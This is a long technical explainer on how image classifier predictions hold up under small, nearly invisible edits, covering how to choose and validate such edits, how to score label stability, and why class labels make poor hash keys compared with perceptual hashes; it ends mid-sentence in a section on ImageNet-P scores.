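# Stability of image classifier predictions under changes that leave an image looking the same, and their use as hash keys

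## Labels, image transformations and hash keys

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image to one class from a list, such as "tabby cat" or "laptop". Classifiers built on neural networks do well on standard tests, but a change that no viewer would notice, such as moving the picture by one pixel, sometimes alters the class they assign. This matters to anyone who relies on the predictions, including anyone who wants to use them to identify images. An image identifier should stay the same when people resize, recompress or lightly edit a picture, so that software can find the picture again. Engineers design perceptual hashes, which are short codes computed from images, for this purpose. A class prediction seems like another candidate, since a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after compression.

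### From pixels to a label

Each pixel of a colour image holds three numbers, usually between 0 and 255, for its red, green and blue intensity. A classifier that accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels therefore has to turn 150,528 numbers into a single class. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes one such network, ResNet-50, whose stacked layers reduce the image to a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each. The network then averages each of those 2,048 quantities over the grid. The resulting vector is the image's embedding, the list of numbers a network uses to represent an image before it chooses a class.

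A final layer combines the numbers in the embedding, using weights learned in training, into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(lₖ) / (exp(l₁) + exp(l₂) + … + exp(l₁₀₀₀)),

where lₖ is the logit of class k and the classifier has 1,000 classes. The label, or top-1 prediction, is the class with the highest score. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it makes no difference whether one reads the label from the logits or from the probabilities.

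The margin is the gap between the highest class score and the second highest. When the scores are logits, exp(margin) is the ratio of the top two probabilities. A margin of 0 is a tie, and a margin of 0.69 means the top class is twice as probable as the second.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) shows that the probability a modern network assigns to its label often differs from the label's actual chance of being correct. *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021) attributes part of this mismatch to the usual training objective, which reaches its minimum only when the correct class has probability 1. Training therefore keeps increasing the margin between the largest logit and the others, so a wide margin is partly a result of the objective.

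The list of classes usually comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, counted 14,197,122 images in the full collection, under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. In work on classifiers, "ImageNet" mostly means the smaller set selected for a yearly competition. That set has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels are not public, so researchers normally evaluate classifiers on the validation images. The photographs came from Flickr and other search engines, and each has exactly one official label.

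An ImageNet picture has one official label but often fits several classes. The organisers made sure that no class sits above another in the WordNet hierarchy, but some classes still overlap in practice, such as "laptop" and "notebook". In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) ran a modern classifier on the training images officially labelled "laptop". It assigned 44.6% of them to "notebook" and 35.8% to "laptop". They also estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from several classes. One picture in the "computer mouse" class contains objects from at least eleven others. A change between two defensible labels for such a picture is less serious than a change from "tabby cat" to "toaster", although both count as label changes.

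Classifiers differ in how they compute the embedding. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and applies the same filter at every position. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches. A 224-pixel image yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network converts each patch into a vector, adds information about the patch's position, and passes the vectors through layers in which each one can draw on all the others. One extra vector passes through the layers with them, and the network derives the label from its final state (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' base model, that vector has 768 numbers. A vision transformer has much less of the two-dimensional layout of images built in than a convolutional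 network does, so it has to learn from data how the patches relate in space.

Zero-shot classifiers have no fixed list of classes. The best-known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one network that embeds images and another that embeds text. To classify an image, a user writes each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a tabby cat." and the text network embeds the sentences. The program then computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between the image's embedding and each sentence's embedding, multiplies the similarities by a learned scale factor, and applies softmax. The scaled similarities serve as logits. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's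 1.28 million labelled examples. Using the sentence template instead of bare class names raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Because wording affects the predictions, reproducing a zero-shot label requires the exact list of classes and sentences used.

### Invariance, equivariance and accuracy

Write f for a classifier, x for an image and T for a transformation such as a shift or a recompression. The classifier is invariant to T if

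f(T(x)) = f(x)

for every image x. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) extends the definition to a set of transformations, all of which must then give the same output. A single exception breaks the definition, so in practice researchers measure how often the equality holds over a sample of images.

Equivariance is a related property, in which the output moves with the input. If a photograph is shifted ten pixels to the right, a program that draws a box around the cat should shift the box ten pixels too, while the label should stay the same. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) defines a representation φ as equivariant to a transformation g if a single map M satisfies φ(gx) ≈ Mφ(x) for every image x. Invariance is the special case in which M changes nothing.

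*Riesz feature representation* (2023) recommends feeding equivariant features to a classifier whose label is invariant. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, explain how a convolutional network can obtain invariance from equivariance. Let r(u) be the response of a filter at position u. Shifting the image shifts the responses by the same amount. The sum of r(u) over all positions then contains the same terms in different places, so neither the sum nor anything computed from it changes. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed averaging over the whole grid to replace heavier final layers, and listed robustness to shifts among the advantages. The argument requires responses at all positions, but most networks skip some to save computation. Lenc and Vedaldi accordingly state that convolutional features are equivariant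 except for boundary and sampling effects.

The definition of invariance does not involve the true label. A program that assigns "dog" to every image is useless as a classifier but invariant to every transformation. Similarly, a classifier that labels a husky "wolf" both before and after compression is wrong both times but invariant on that image. Labels can also change without changing accuracy. If compressing 1,000 photographs turns 30 correct labels into wrong ones and 30 wrong labels into correct ones, accuracy stays the same even though at least 60 labels have changed. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports pairs of classifiers with similar accuracy but different invariance, so stability should be measured directly rather than inferred from accuracy.

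Measuring invariance doesn't require true labels, so any set of photographs will do. *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022) defines a score computed from only the predicted class and its probability for an image and its transformed copy. The score is zero if the two classes differ and high only if both predictions are confident. Even on this stricter score, a program that assigned "dog" to every image with probability 1 would get the maximum.

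### One photograph after three edits

The example below uses an invented photograph of a striped cat and made-up probabilities. The ImageNet classes "tabby" and "tiger cat" have overlapping definitions. Each edit starts from the original photograph.

| Version | "tabby" | "tiger cat" | All other classes | Margin (logits) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.91 | tabby |
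| Recompressed | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.85 | tabby |
| Slightly brighter | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.08 | tabby |
| Shifted by one pixel | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.07 | tiger cat |

Recompression keeps the label and barely changes the probabilities. Brightening lowers the probability of "tabby" by a third and removes nearly all of its margin, but the label stays the same, so a count of label changes would miss the disturbance. The shifted copy has almost the same probabilities as the brightened one, but its label changes because "tiger cat" is now slightly more probable than "tabby".

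Azulay and Weiss measure these two effects separately. They report how often the label changes after a one-pixel change, and the average absolute change in the probability of the class that was originally on top. They use the second measure to check that label changes are not only the result of near-ties between the two leading classes. For the cat, this measure would be 0.01, 0.21 and 0.23 for the three edits. In this invented example, the top class had a fairly large lead and the shift changed the probabilities a lot, so the flip is not just the result of a near-tie. If the photograph's official label is "tiger cat", the shift corrected a mistake, but the label change still counts as a flip.

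Those three edits were chosen without looking at the classifier's output, and results on stability depend heavily on this. Azulay and Weiss stress that they apply a fixed one-pixel change to every image and do not search for one that will fool the network, as an adversary would. If an image keeps its label under 99 of 100 possible shifts, a random shift has a 1% chance of changing the label, but an adversary who can try all 100 is certain to find the one that does.

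A search can use ordinary transformations such as shifts, rotations and changes of scale. For each image, Fawzi and Frossard looked for the smallest combination of such transformations that changes the label, and used its size as the image's invariance score. Because the score describes only the nearest failure, it does not directly estimate how often an edit made for an unrelated reason would change the label.

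### Hashes and keys

A key is a value computed from an image and used to look that image up. Software commonly gets keys from a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a short value of fixed length. The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US standards institute NIST, specifies cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit output. It states that any change to the input will very probably change the output, and that finding two inputs with the same output is computationally infeasible. Farid's *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* gives an example using MD5, an older cryptographic hash function. The MD5 hash of the text "An Overview of Perceptual Hashing" begins 7b2cc72c. Changing the first letter to lower case produces an unrelated hash that begins 6df033f2. Changing one pixel of an image file has the same effect.

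Some applications need a hash that changes whenever the pixels change. *PP-Mark* (2026), a watermarking scheme for AI-generated images, ties each proof of origin to a SHA-256 hash of the pixels, on the grounds that a hash shared by two different images would weaken the tie. As a result, harmless edits invalidate the proof. The same sensitivity makes copies harder to find. *Dataset Collections* (2026) describes a search for duplicate medical scans that uses 4,096-bit perceptual hashes, because routine preprocessing would leave two copies of one scan with unrelated cryptographic hashes.

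A perceptual hash is a short code designed to stay nearly the same when someone edits an image slightly, but to differ between different images. Farid introduces the idea with a deliberately poor hash, the average red, green and blue values of the whole picture. A photograph of a welder gets (92, 88, 73) and one of a sunflower gets (155, 153, 17). Resizing or recompression might change the welder's code to (91, 88, 73), which is close enough for a program to accept as a match. But this hash has only 16,777,216 possible values, and any two different pictures with the same average colour receive the same key, which is called a collision.

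Practical perceptual hashes keep more of the picture. The widely used pHash records an image's coarse pattern of light and dark in 64 bits. Programs compare two such codes by their Hamming distance, the number of positions at which the bits differ. Codes of unrelated images should differ in about half their bits, as McKeown and Buchanan (2022) explain in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*. Some hashes fall far short of that. In a collection of a million photographs, a 44-bit hash based on colour produced three codes that were each shared by more than 20,000 images. pHash does much better. *MONET* (2026) reports that pHash, used to remove duplicates from a large image collection, was robust to mild recompression and resizing but sensitive to flips, crops and colour shifts. pHash also gave a pill icon, a shoe and an SD card codes within one bit of each other, because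 all three images showed a small object centred on white.

A key for images must therefore be what Farid calls "resilient" and "distinct", meaning that an image keeps its key after editing and different images get different keys. *Chronology of Multi-Agent Interactions for Provenance of Evolving Information* (2025) describes how these requirements conflict, since a code that ignores more edits also tells fewer images apart. Resilience is the same property as invariance. The program that labels every image "dog" is completely resilient but cannot tell any two images apart, whereas SHA-256 tells different images apart but gives an image a new key after any edit.

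A classifier's label has two weaknesses as a hash key. First, a plain lookup by label needs an exact match, so if the shifted cat is filed under "tabby", a program looking under "tiger cat" will not find it. A perceptual hash is more tolerant, because two codes that differ in three bits can still count as a match. Second, an ImageNet classifier has at most 1,000 labels to use as keys, and it is trained to assign the same label to different images of the same kind of object. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, points out that perceptual hashing compares images and not the things they depict, so very different photographs of one item do not match. A classifier that works properly gives those photographs the same label, so they collide when the label is used as a key.

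## Choosing transformations that leave an image looking the same

Any measurement of label stability depends on which edits are tested. A new label may be correct after a crop that removes half of a photograph, but it is a defect after a shift too small to see. A test therefore needs a set of edits, a strength for each, and evidence that people still see the same picture afterwards.

An edited copy can count as "the same picture" by three standards. Under the strictest, viewers can't tell it from the original. The middle standard allows a visible difference, such as a darker sky, as long as people recognise the photograph. The loosest requires only that they see the same kind of object. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used the loosest standard in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. They showed edited images to about 2,000 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether there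 was a car. They measured the strength of each edit with VIF, an automatic estimate of how much visual information survives. Under JPEG compression, people's answers held steady until the estimated loss reached 94%, at which point a copy looks nothing like the original. Under contrast changes, their answers became less consistent from a loss of 28%. The middle standard suits hash keys best, because a key should stay the same even when an image is visibly damaged.

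### Families of edits and their strength

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known ready-made set of altered images. It covers 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five strengths. A companion set, ImageNet-P, applies gentler changes over sequences of more than 30 frames, such as sliding a picture sideways one pixel at a time. Neighbouring frames look alike, but the last frame can differ visibly from the first, so it matters which two frames a test compares.

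The same parameter value changes some images more visibly than others. Brightening a dark photograph reveals objects, while the same setting washes out objects in a bright one. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) therefore samples edits across the whole range of visual change, again measured with VIF, and finds that ImageNet-C covers only part of that range. VIF can measure pixel-level damage such as noise and blur, but not shifts or rotations.

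Two studies directly measured how people perceive geometric edits. Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, showed observers an original next to an edited copy and asked them to pick out the edited one. Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues (2024), in *RAID-Database*, studied stronger edits, with 105 observers and more than 20,000 comparisons. The table lists their results and the content each edit puts at risk.

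| Edit | Parameter to vary | Where people begin to notice | What can disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | Pixels or degrees of visual angle | About 0.23° | Content at one border |
| Resize | Scale factor | About 1.03 | Fine detail, when shrinking |
| Rotation | Angle | About 3.6°; a clear horizon makes it more visible | Corners |
| Crop | Share of the area removed | Depends on what was at the edge | Whole objects |
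| Flip | None: it is on or off | At once, if there is text | Reading direction, left and right |
| Brightness, contrast | Amount added or multiplied | Depends on the original | Detail in areas that turn pure black or white |
| Colour | Direction and size of the colour shift | Sooner for red–green than for yellow–blue | Colours that identify an object |
| JPEG compression | Quality setting | Differs between images | Fine texture |
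| Blur | Width of the blur | Sooner where there is fine detail | Small print, texture |
| Noise | Variance | Sooner in flat areas such as sky | Faint detail |

Visual angle is the angle an object spans at the viewer's eye, so it depends on the screen and the viewing distance. On the screen that Daudén-Oliver and colleagues used, 0.23° is roughly 15 pixels. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, found a much lower limit. They showed 30 people pairs of 256-pixel crops side by side and asked whether the two were the same. People answered "same" for 93.3% of identical pairs, 80.7% of pairs one pixel apart, 56.0% at two pixels and 10.0% at nine. The participants knew that some pairs contained a shift, and the crops' straight edges probably helped them, since objects cut off at the border can reveal the shift. Daudén-Oliver and colleagues removed that cue by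 showing each picture in a circle with soft edges. A one-pixel shift is therefore hard to see but not invisible, and a threshold in pixels is hard to interpret without the viewing conditions.

How much an image can be compressed before people notice varies from picture to picture. The KonJND-1k database records, for 1,008 images, the point at which an average observer notices the damage from JPEG or a newer format called BPG. The image-management company Cloudinary points out that each image was compressed with only one of the two formats, so the data can't be used to compare them.

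### Asking people

The most direct way to check that a transformation leaves an image looking the same is a same-or-different test. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) showed people an original for one second and, after a quarter-second gap, the edited version for one second, then asked whether the two were the same. The test must include identical pairs, because people sometimes report differences that aren't there. In Ghildyal and Liu's study, people reported a difference between identical images 6.7% of the time, and the 19.3% who saw a one-pixel shift should be compared with that rate.

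The wording of the question put to viewers matters too. In their pilot study, Ghildyal and Liu asked whether two images "looked the same", and participants didn't know whether this meant the objects or the picture quality. Telling participants about possible shifts cleared up the confusion but probably made them more alert to shifts than ordinary viewers.

Observers asked to pick out the edited copy would be right 50% of the time by guessing. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues set the detection threshold at 75% correct, so people still see many of the edits at the threshold. Edits meant to be invisible should be well below it.

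Many datasets record which of two edited copies is closer to the original. These comparisons are useful for ranking distance measures, but they don't show whether either copy looks the same as the original, and both may look very different from it.

### Pixel error and SSIM

People are slow and expensive, so most tests use a computed distance. The simplest is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values. It is often converted to decibels as the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

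PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE).

A higher PSNR means a smaller error, but PSNR can track appearance badly, as three invented cases show. Adding 10 to every value of a 224-pixel image gives an MSE of 100 and a PSNR of 28.1 decibels. Painting out a 20-by-20-pixel object, with a change of 100 at each of its pixels, gives an MSE of only 80, because the object covers less than 1% of the image. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes by one pixel changes every pixel by 255, the largest error possible, yet the pattern looks the same. Shifting a natural photograph is less extreme, but every sharp edge adds to the error in the same way. Zhang and colleagues note that blur changes an image's appearance a lot but its pixel values little.

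The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. With μ₁ and μ₂ as the mean brightness of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² as their variances, σ₁₂ as their covariance, and c and c′ as small constants,

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + c′) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c′)).

The first factor compares brightness and the second compares contrast and structure. The program averages the result over all windows, and identical images score 1. A mild change in brightness lowers the SSIM score only slightly, but SSIM compares windows at the same position, so the shifted stripes score close to −1, the lowest possible value.

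*An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) tested how a one-pixel shift affects measures of image similarity on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. The shift lowered agreement with people's same-or-different answers by almost 12 points for two traditional measures, one of them a version of SSIM, and by less than one point for PIM, the learned measure that the paper introduced.

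### Distances computed by neural networks

LPIPS, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, passes both images through a network trained for another task, usually ImageNet classification, and compares what the layers produce. At each position in a layer the network has a list of numbers. LPIPS scales each list to length 1, subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies the differences by weights, and adds up their squares. It then averages over positions and adds up the layers:

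d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗ − ŷ₀ₗ)‖²,

where layer l has Hₗ by Wₗ positions, ŷₗ and ŷ₀ₗ are the scaled lists at a position, and wₗ holds the weights, which Zhang and colleagues fitted to human choices. Even without that fitting, three ImageNet classifiers agreed with people's choices 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, against 63.2% for pixel error and 63.1% for SSIM. People themselves reached only 73.9%, because they often disagree with one another.

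LPIPS is also sensitive to small shifts. Ghildyal and Liu took two damaged copies of a patch, noted which one a measure ranked closer to the original, and shifted both copies by one pixel. On 64-pixel patches, the ranking reversed in 12.3% of cases for pixel error, 13.1% for SSIM and 6.8% for LPIPS. A redesigned LPIPS reduced this to 3.5%. LPIPS can also be too tolerant. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025) suggests that LPIPS misses some visible changes in position or texture because its underlying network is insensitive to them.

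DreamSim (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) compares whole images by the distance between their embeddings. It combines several large vision networks, including CLIP, and its developers tuned it on about 20,000 sets of three generated images. It picked the same image as people 96.16% of the time, much higher than the LPIPS figures, partly because Fu and colleagues designed the collection around choices on which people agree. DreamSim gives a lot of weight to foreground objects and layout, so two different photographs of similar dogs in similar poses may be close together. A small distance therefore doesn't prove that one image is an edited copy of the other.

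A single cut-off on such a scale may not suit every edit. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested this on six measures. They used human ratings of ordinary image damage to estimate the distance at which people begin to notice a change, then found the rotation that produced the same distance. On ImageNet photographs, LPIPS and SSIM reached that distance at 0.15°, but people didn't notice a rotation until 3.6°. A cut-off suited to noise and compression would therefore reject rotations that people don't notice. None of the six measures matched people on all the edits, which is a good reason to calibrate the cut-off separately for each family of edits.

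#### Better classifiers, worse judges of similarity

Zhang and colleagues found that networks with better features for classification also tended to match human similarity judgements better. Kumar and Cubuk (2022), in *Do Modern ImageNet Classifiers Accurately Predict Perceptual Similarity?*, compared many later ResNets and vision transformers, and found that agreement with people rose with accuracy only up to a point and then fell. The networks that agreed most with people classified only 20% to 40% of small ImageNet images correctly. Stopping training early raised agreement from 68.2 to 69.7 for ResNet-50 and by 1.9 points for ResNet-200. Two vision transformers agreed most with people at 6% and 12% of their standard widths.

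These differences are small, and Kumar and Cubuk call the exact explanation a mystery. Classifiers may improve partly by discarding visible details that don't affect the class. Whatever the cause, high ImageNet accuracy is no reason to trust a network's distances.

#### Measures that resist deliberate changes

Learned distances are vulnerable to deliberate attack, as classifiers are. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, letting an attacker change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. One CLIP model agreed with people on 85.1% of DreamSim's image sets before the attack and on none after it. They then retrained the model to minimise how far the worst change within this limit could move an image's embedding, which raised agreement to 91.1% without an attack and 71.8% under one.

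The first of those gains is surprising because robust training usually lowers ordinary performance. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) also cites evidence that distances in robust networks follow human judgements more closely. However, the retrained CLIP model kept only 20.3% agreement under attack on Zhang and colleagues' patches, so its resistance depends heavily on the kind of image.

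### When one network certifies the test of another

Filtering edited photographs by LPIPS distance can understate how often a classifier changes its label. LPIPS relies on a network much like the classifier, so edits that strongly affect one tend to strongly affect the other. Suppose a test covers 1,000 edited photographs that all look unchanged to people, and the classifier changes its label on 100 of them, a true flip rate of 10%. As a precaution, a researcher removes the 80 photographs with the largest LPIPS distance from their originals, and 50 of these are flips. The remaining 920 photographs contain 50 flips, so the measured rate falls to 5.4%.

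The filter can also wrongly accept an edit. If both networks are insensitive to a change that people notice, such as mirrored lettering, the edit passes and the unchanged label counts as a success.

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) filters out generated images that no longer show the intended object. A filter based on CLIP alone removed 90% of these, but it also removed 36% of the good images, especially the hard ones. As a result, ResNet-50 lost less accuracy on the filtered images than on a set that people had sorted by hand. Dünkel and colleagues then combined CLIP with DINOv2, a network trained without labels, and used no ImageNet-trained networks in the filter. The new filter wrongly removed 12% of the good images and brought the accuracy curve closer to the one for the hand-sorted set.

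Human judgements are the best way to avoid this problem. If they are too expensive, a measure that doesn't use a deep network at least doesn't share the classifier's features. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) proposes one such measure, and *A new Image Similarity Metric* (2026) proposes another, which scores texture and colour separately. A still safer approach is to use any computed distance only to select doubtful pairs for human review, and to report the flip rate with and without the pairs the reviewers reject.

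### Crops, mirror images, grey copies and snow

Suppose a photograph of a desk is labelled "computer mouse", and cropping a tenth of its width removes the mouse. Most people would still recognise the photograph, so its hash key should stay the same, but the label is now wrong. A test of label stability should therefore include only crops that keep the labelled object in the frame, while a test of hash keys should include all crops that people recognise as the same photograph. Pixel error and SSIM can't determine which crops to include, because they require two images of the same size with their contents aligned.

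A flip moves pixels to the other side of the image without changing their values. This is harmless for most photographs of cats, but it makes a page of text unreadable, even though "menu" may still be the right class. DreamSim won't reliably detect this problem because flips have little effect on its score. Images with lettering, clock faces or road signs belong in a separate group or outside the test.

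Removing colour usually leaves a scene recognisable, but ImageNet has a class for Granny Smith apples, which are green. Nobody can be sure that an apple in a grey copy is a Granny Smith, so a change of label is reasonable. SSIM is often computed on brightness alone, which would give the original and the grey copy a nearly perfect score. CIEDE2000, which *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) uses alongside SSIM and LPIPS, would measure the colour difference but not whether the class depends on it.

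Snow is different again because it adds something to the scene. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the snow in ImageNet-C as visually obstructive. Dünkel and colleagues use an image generator that can increase the snow gradually, and high settings sometimes make the object unrecognisable. They also warn that the generator may change other things along with the weather, so snow isn't always the cause of a wrong label. Generated snow is a fair test of how a classifier handles bad weather, but it doesn't belong in a set of edits that preserve appearance unless people have checked each strength.

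### Side effects of the editing software

Rotating an image or shifting it by half a pixel requires estimating values between the existing pixels. The usual methods (nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic interpolation) give different results, and some blur the picture slightly. A label change after a 2° rotation may therefore come from the blur rather than the rotation. Resizing can also introduce a small shift. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues avoided this by using only scale factors that gave images an even number of pixels across.

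A shift also leaves an empty strip at one border. Filling it with black adds a hard edge that was not in the photograph, and a cyclic shift fills it with content from the opposite side. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues surrounded each photograph with mirrored copies of itself before moving it. If a larger photograph is available, moving a cropping window across it is better, because real content then enters the frame. For their tests of distance measures, Ghildyal and Liu cropped shifted and unshifted images to the same size, so that image size could not explain any difference between them.

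Saving an edited image as a JPEG changes it further. Hendrycks and Dietterich store ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEGs, so their noisy images also contain some compression artifacts. Comparing the edited image with an unedited copy saved the same way controls for this.

Preprocessing can change the size of an edit. Many ImageNet programs shrink the image's shorter side to 256 pixels and then crop the centre. If the shorter side was 1,000 pixels, shifting the original by one pixel shifts the classifier's input by about a quarter of a pixel, which is a different test from shifting the input itself by one pixel.

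### Checklist before testing

1. State whether viewers must be unable to see the edit, must recognise the same photograph, or must only see the same kind of object.
2. List every edit with its exact parameter values, and say whether the program applies it before or after resizing for the classifier.
3. Set the strongest value in each family from human judgements, including some identical pairs, and record the screen, viewing distance and question.
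4. If a computed distance replaces people, calibrate it for each family and check that it doesn't use the tested classifier or a close relative.
5. Write rules for text, colour-dependent classes and objects near the border, and apply them before looking at any predictions.
6. Fix the interpolation method, border filling, file format and software versions.
7. Run the unedited images through the same steps with the edit set to zero. Any label that changes here comes from the processing.
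8. Decide in advance which pairs to exclude, and keep the excluded ones so that others can recompute the result.

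## Scoring how stable the predictions are

Once the images and edits are chosen, the classifier gives every copy a label and a list of probabilities. Researchers reduce these outputs to a single score in many ways, and these scores can rank the same classifiers differently. In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the images, T₁ to Tₘ are the edits, f(x) is the label of image x, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

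### Consistency and flip rate

Consistency is the share of image and edit pairs for which the label stays the same:

consistency = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[f(Tⱼ(xᵢ)) = f(xᵢ)].

The flip rate is one minus consistency. Neither measures how serious a label change is, or how much the probabilities change when the top class stays the same.

Published figures for consistency are often not comparable because papers compare different pairs of images. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) compares a shifted copy with the original, as in the formula. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) compares two randomly shifted copies, which usually gives a lower figure. Suppose a picture keeps its original label under 90% of shifts and gets a single other label under the remaining 10%. The first method gives 90%, and the second gives 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, the probability that two random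 shifts produce the same label.

Papers also differ in the range of shifts they test. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) draws shifts from 0 to 32 pixels, and *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) uses diagonal shifts of 1 to 64 pixels. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) also tests shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Under these fractional shifts, a network with nearly perfect consistency under whole-pixel shifts did only slightly better than an ordinary network.

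Papers also differ on whether a higher "consistency" score means more stable predictions. *Alias-Free Convnets* defines consistency as the percentage of predictions that change, although its perfect score is 100%. *From CNNs to Shift-Invariant Twin Models Based on Complex Wavelets* (2022) gives "consistency" as another name for how often two shifted copies of an image get different labels, which is a flip rate.

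### Worst-case stability

Worst-case stability is the share of images whose label survives every edit in the set:

worst-case stability = (1/n) Σᵢ Πⱼ 1[f(Tⱼ(xᵢ)) = f(xᵢ)].

The product is 1 only if all its factors are 1, so an image fails if even one edit flips its prediction. Shifman and Weiss call this measure adversarial robustness, because an adversary who can pick any edit in the set succeeds on exactly the images that fail.

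Worst-case stability can't be higher than consistency, and adding edits to the set can lower it but never raise it, so a score for 8 shifts isn't comparable with one for 80. The gap between worst-case stability and consistency depends on how often the edits change the labels of the same images. If each of eight edits changes the label of 2% of images, consistency is 98%. Worst-case stability is also 98% if all eight edits affect the same images, but 84% if each affects different ones.

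Some tests also require the label to be correct. In one of Zhang's tests, an adversary may shift an image by up to two pixels in each direction, and the classifier passes only if it labels the image correctly at all 25 positions. This measure, often called robust accuracy, mixes stability with ordinary accuracy.

A single score can also hide large differences between classifiers. In *ML4ML*, Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021) picked twelve networks with almost the same robust accuracy under rotations of up to 15°. For every pair of angles, they measured how much the networks' confidence and internal signals differed. Some networks changed smoothly as the angle grew, while others changed abruptly or reacted differently to left and right rotations. Liao and colleagues classed five networks as invariant to rotation and seven as not. A plot of the flip rate against the strength of the edit would show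 some of these differences and takes no extra work to produce.

### Mean absolute change in probability

Azulay and Weiss check for near-ties with the mean absolute change in the top class's probability. If c is the label of the original image xᵢ and p_c is the probability of that class,

mean absolute change = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ |p_c(Tⱼ(xᵢ)) − p_c(xᵢ)|.

A score based on the change in probability depends on how confident the classifier is in general. Suppose a classifier with two classes has a margin of 2 in its logits, and an edit reduces the margin to 1. The probability of the top class falls from 0.88 to 0.73, a change of 0.15. If all the logits were divided by 2, every label would stay the same, but the same edit would change the probability by only 0.11. Hendrycks and Dietterich leave probabilities out of their scores for this reason.

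Zhang uses a related measure, the standard deviation of the correct class's probability over all possible shifts of an image. It doesn't require choosing one position as the original, but it does require the true label.

The table below uses invented numbers to show how these measures can give conflicting results. Each cell gives the probability of the class that ranked first for the original image, and "flip" means that another class now ranks above it.

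| Image | Original | Shifted | Recompressed | Brightened | Blurred | Survives all four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Bus | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Laptop | 0.46 | 0.44, flip | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.41, flip | No |
| Mug | 0.48 | 0.46, flip | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.50 | No |
| Dog | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.30, flip | No |
| Consistency | | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% | |
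| Mean absolute change | | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.226 | 0.114 | |

There are 4 flips among the 20 pairs, so consistency is 80%. Only the cat and the bus keep their labels under all four edits, so worst-case stability is 40%. If all four flips had been on the laptop, consistency would still be 80%, but worst-case stability would rise to 80%.

The mean absolute change in probability over all 20 pairs is 0.091, and this measure ranks the edits differently from the flip rate. Brightening never changes a label, but its mean absolute change is 14 times that of the shift, which changes two labels, both in near-ties. The flip rate is the right measure for someone who will use only the label. The change in probability is more useful as a warning, because a slightly stronger brightening might well change several labels.

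### ImageNet-P's scores

For most of the edits in ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each frame of a sequence with the one before it. With s sequences of k frames each, the flip probability is

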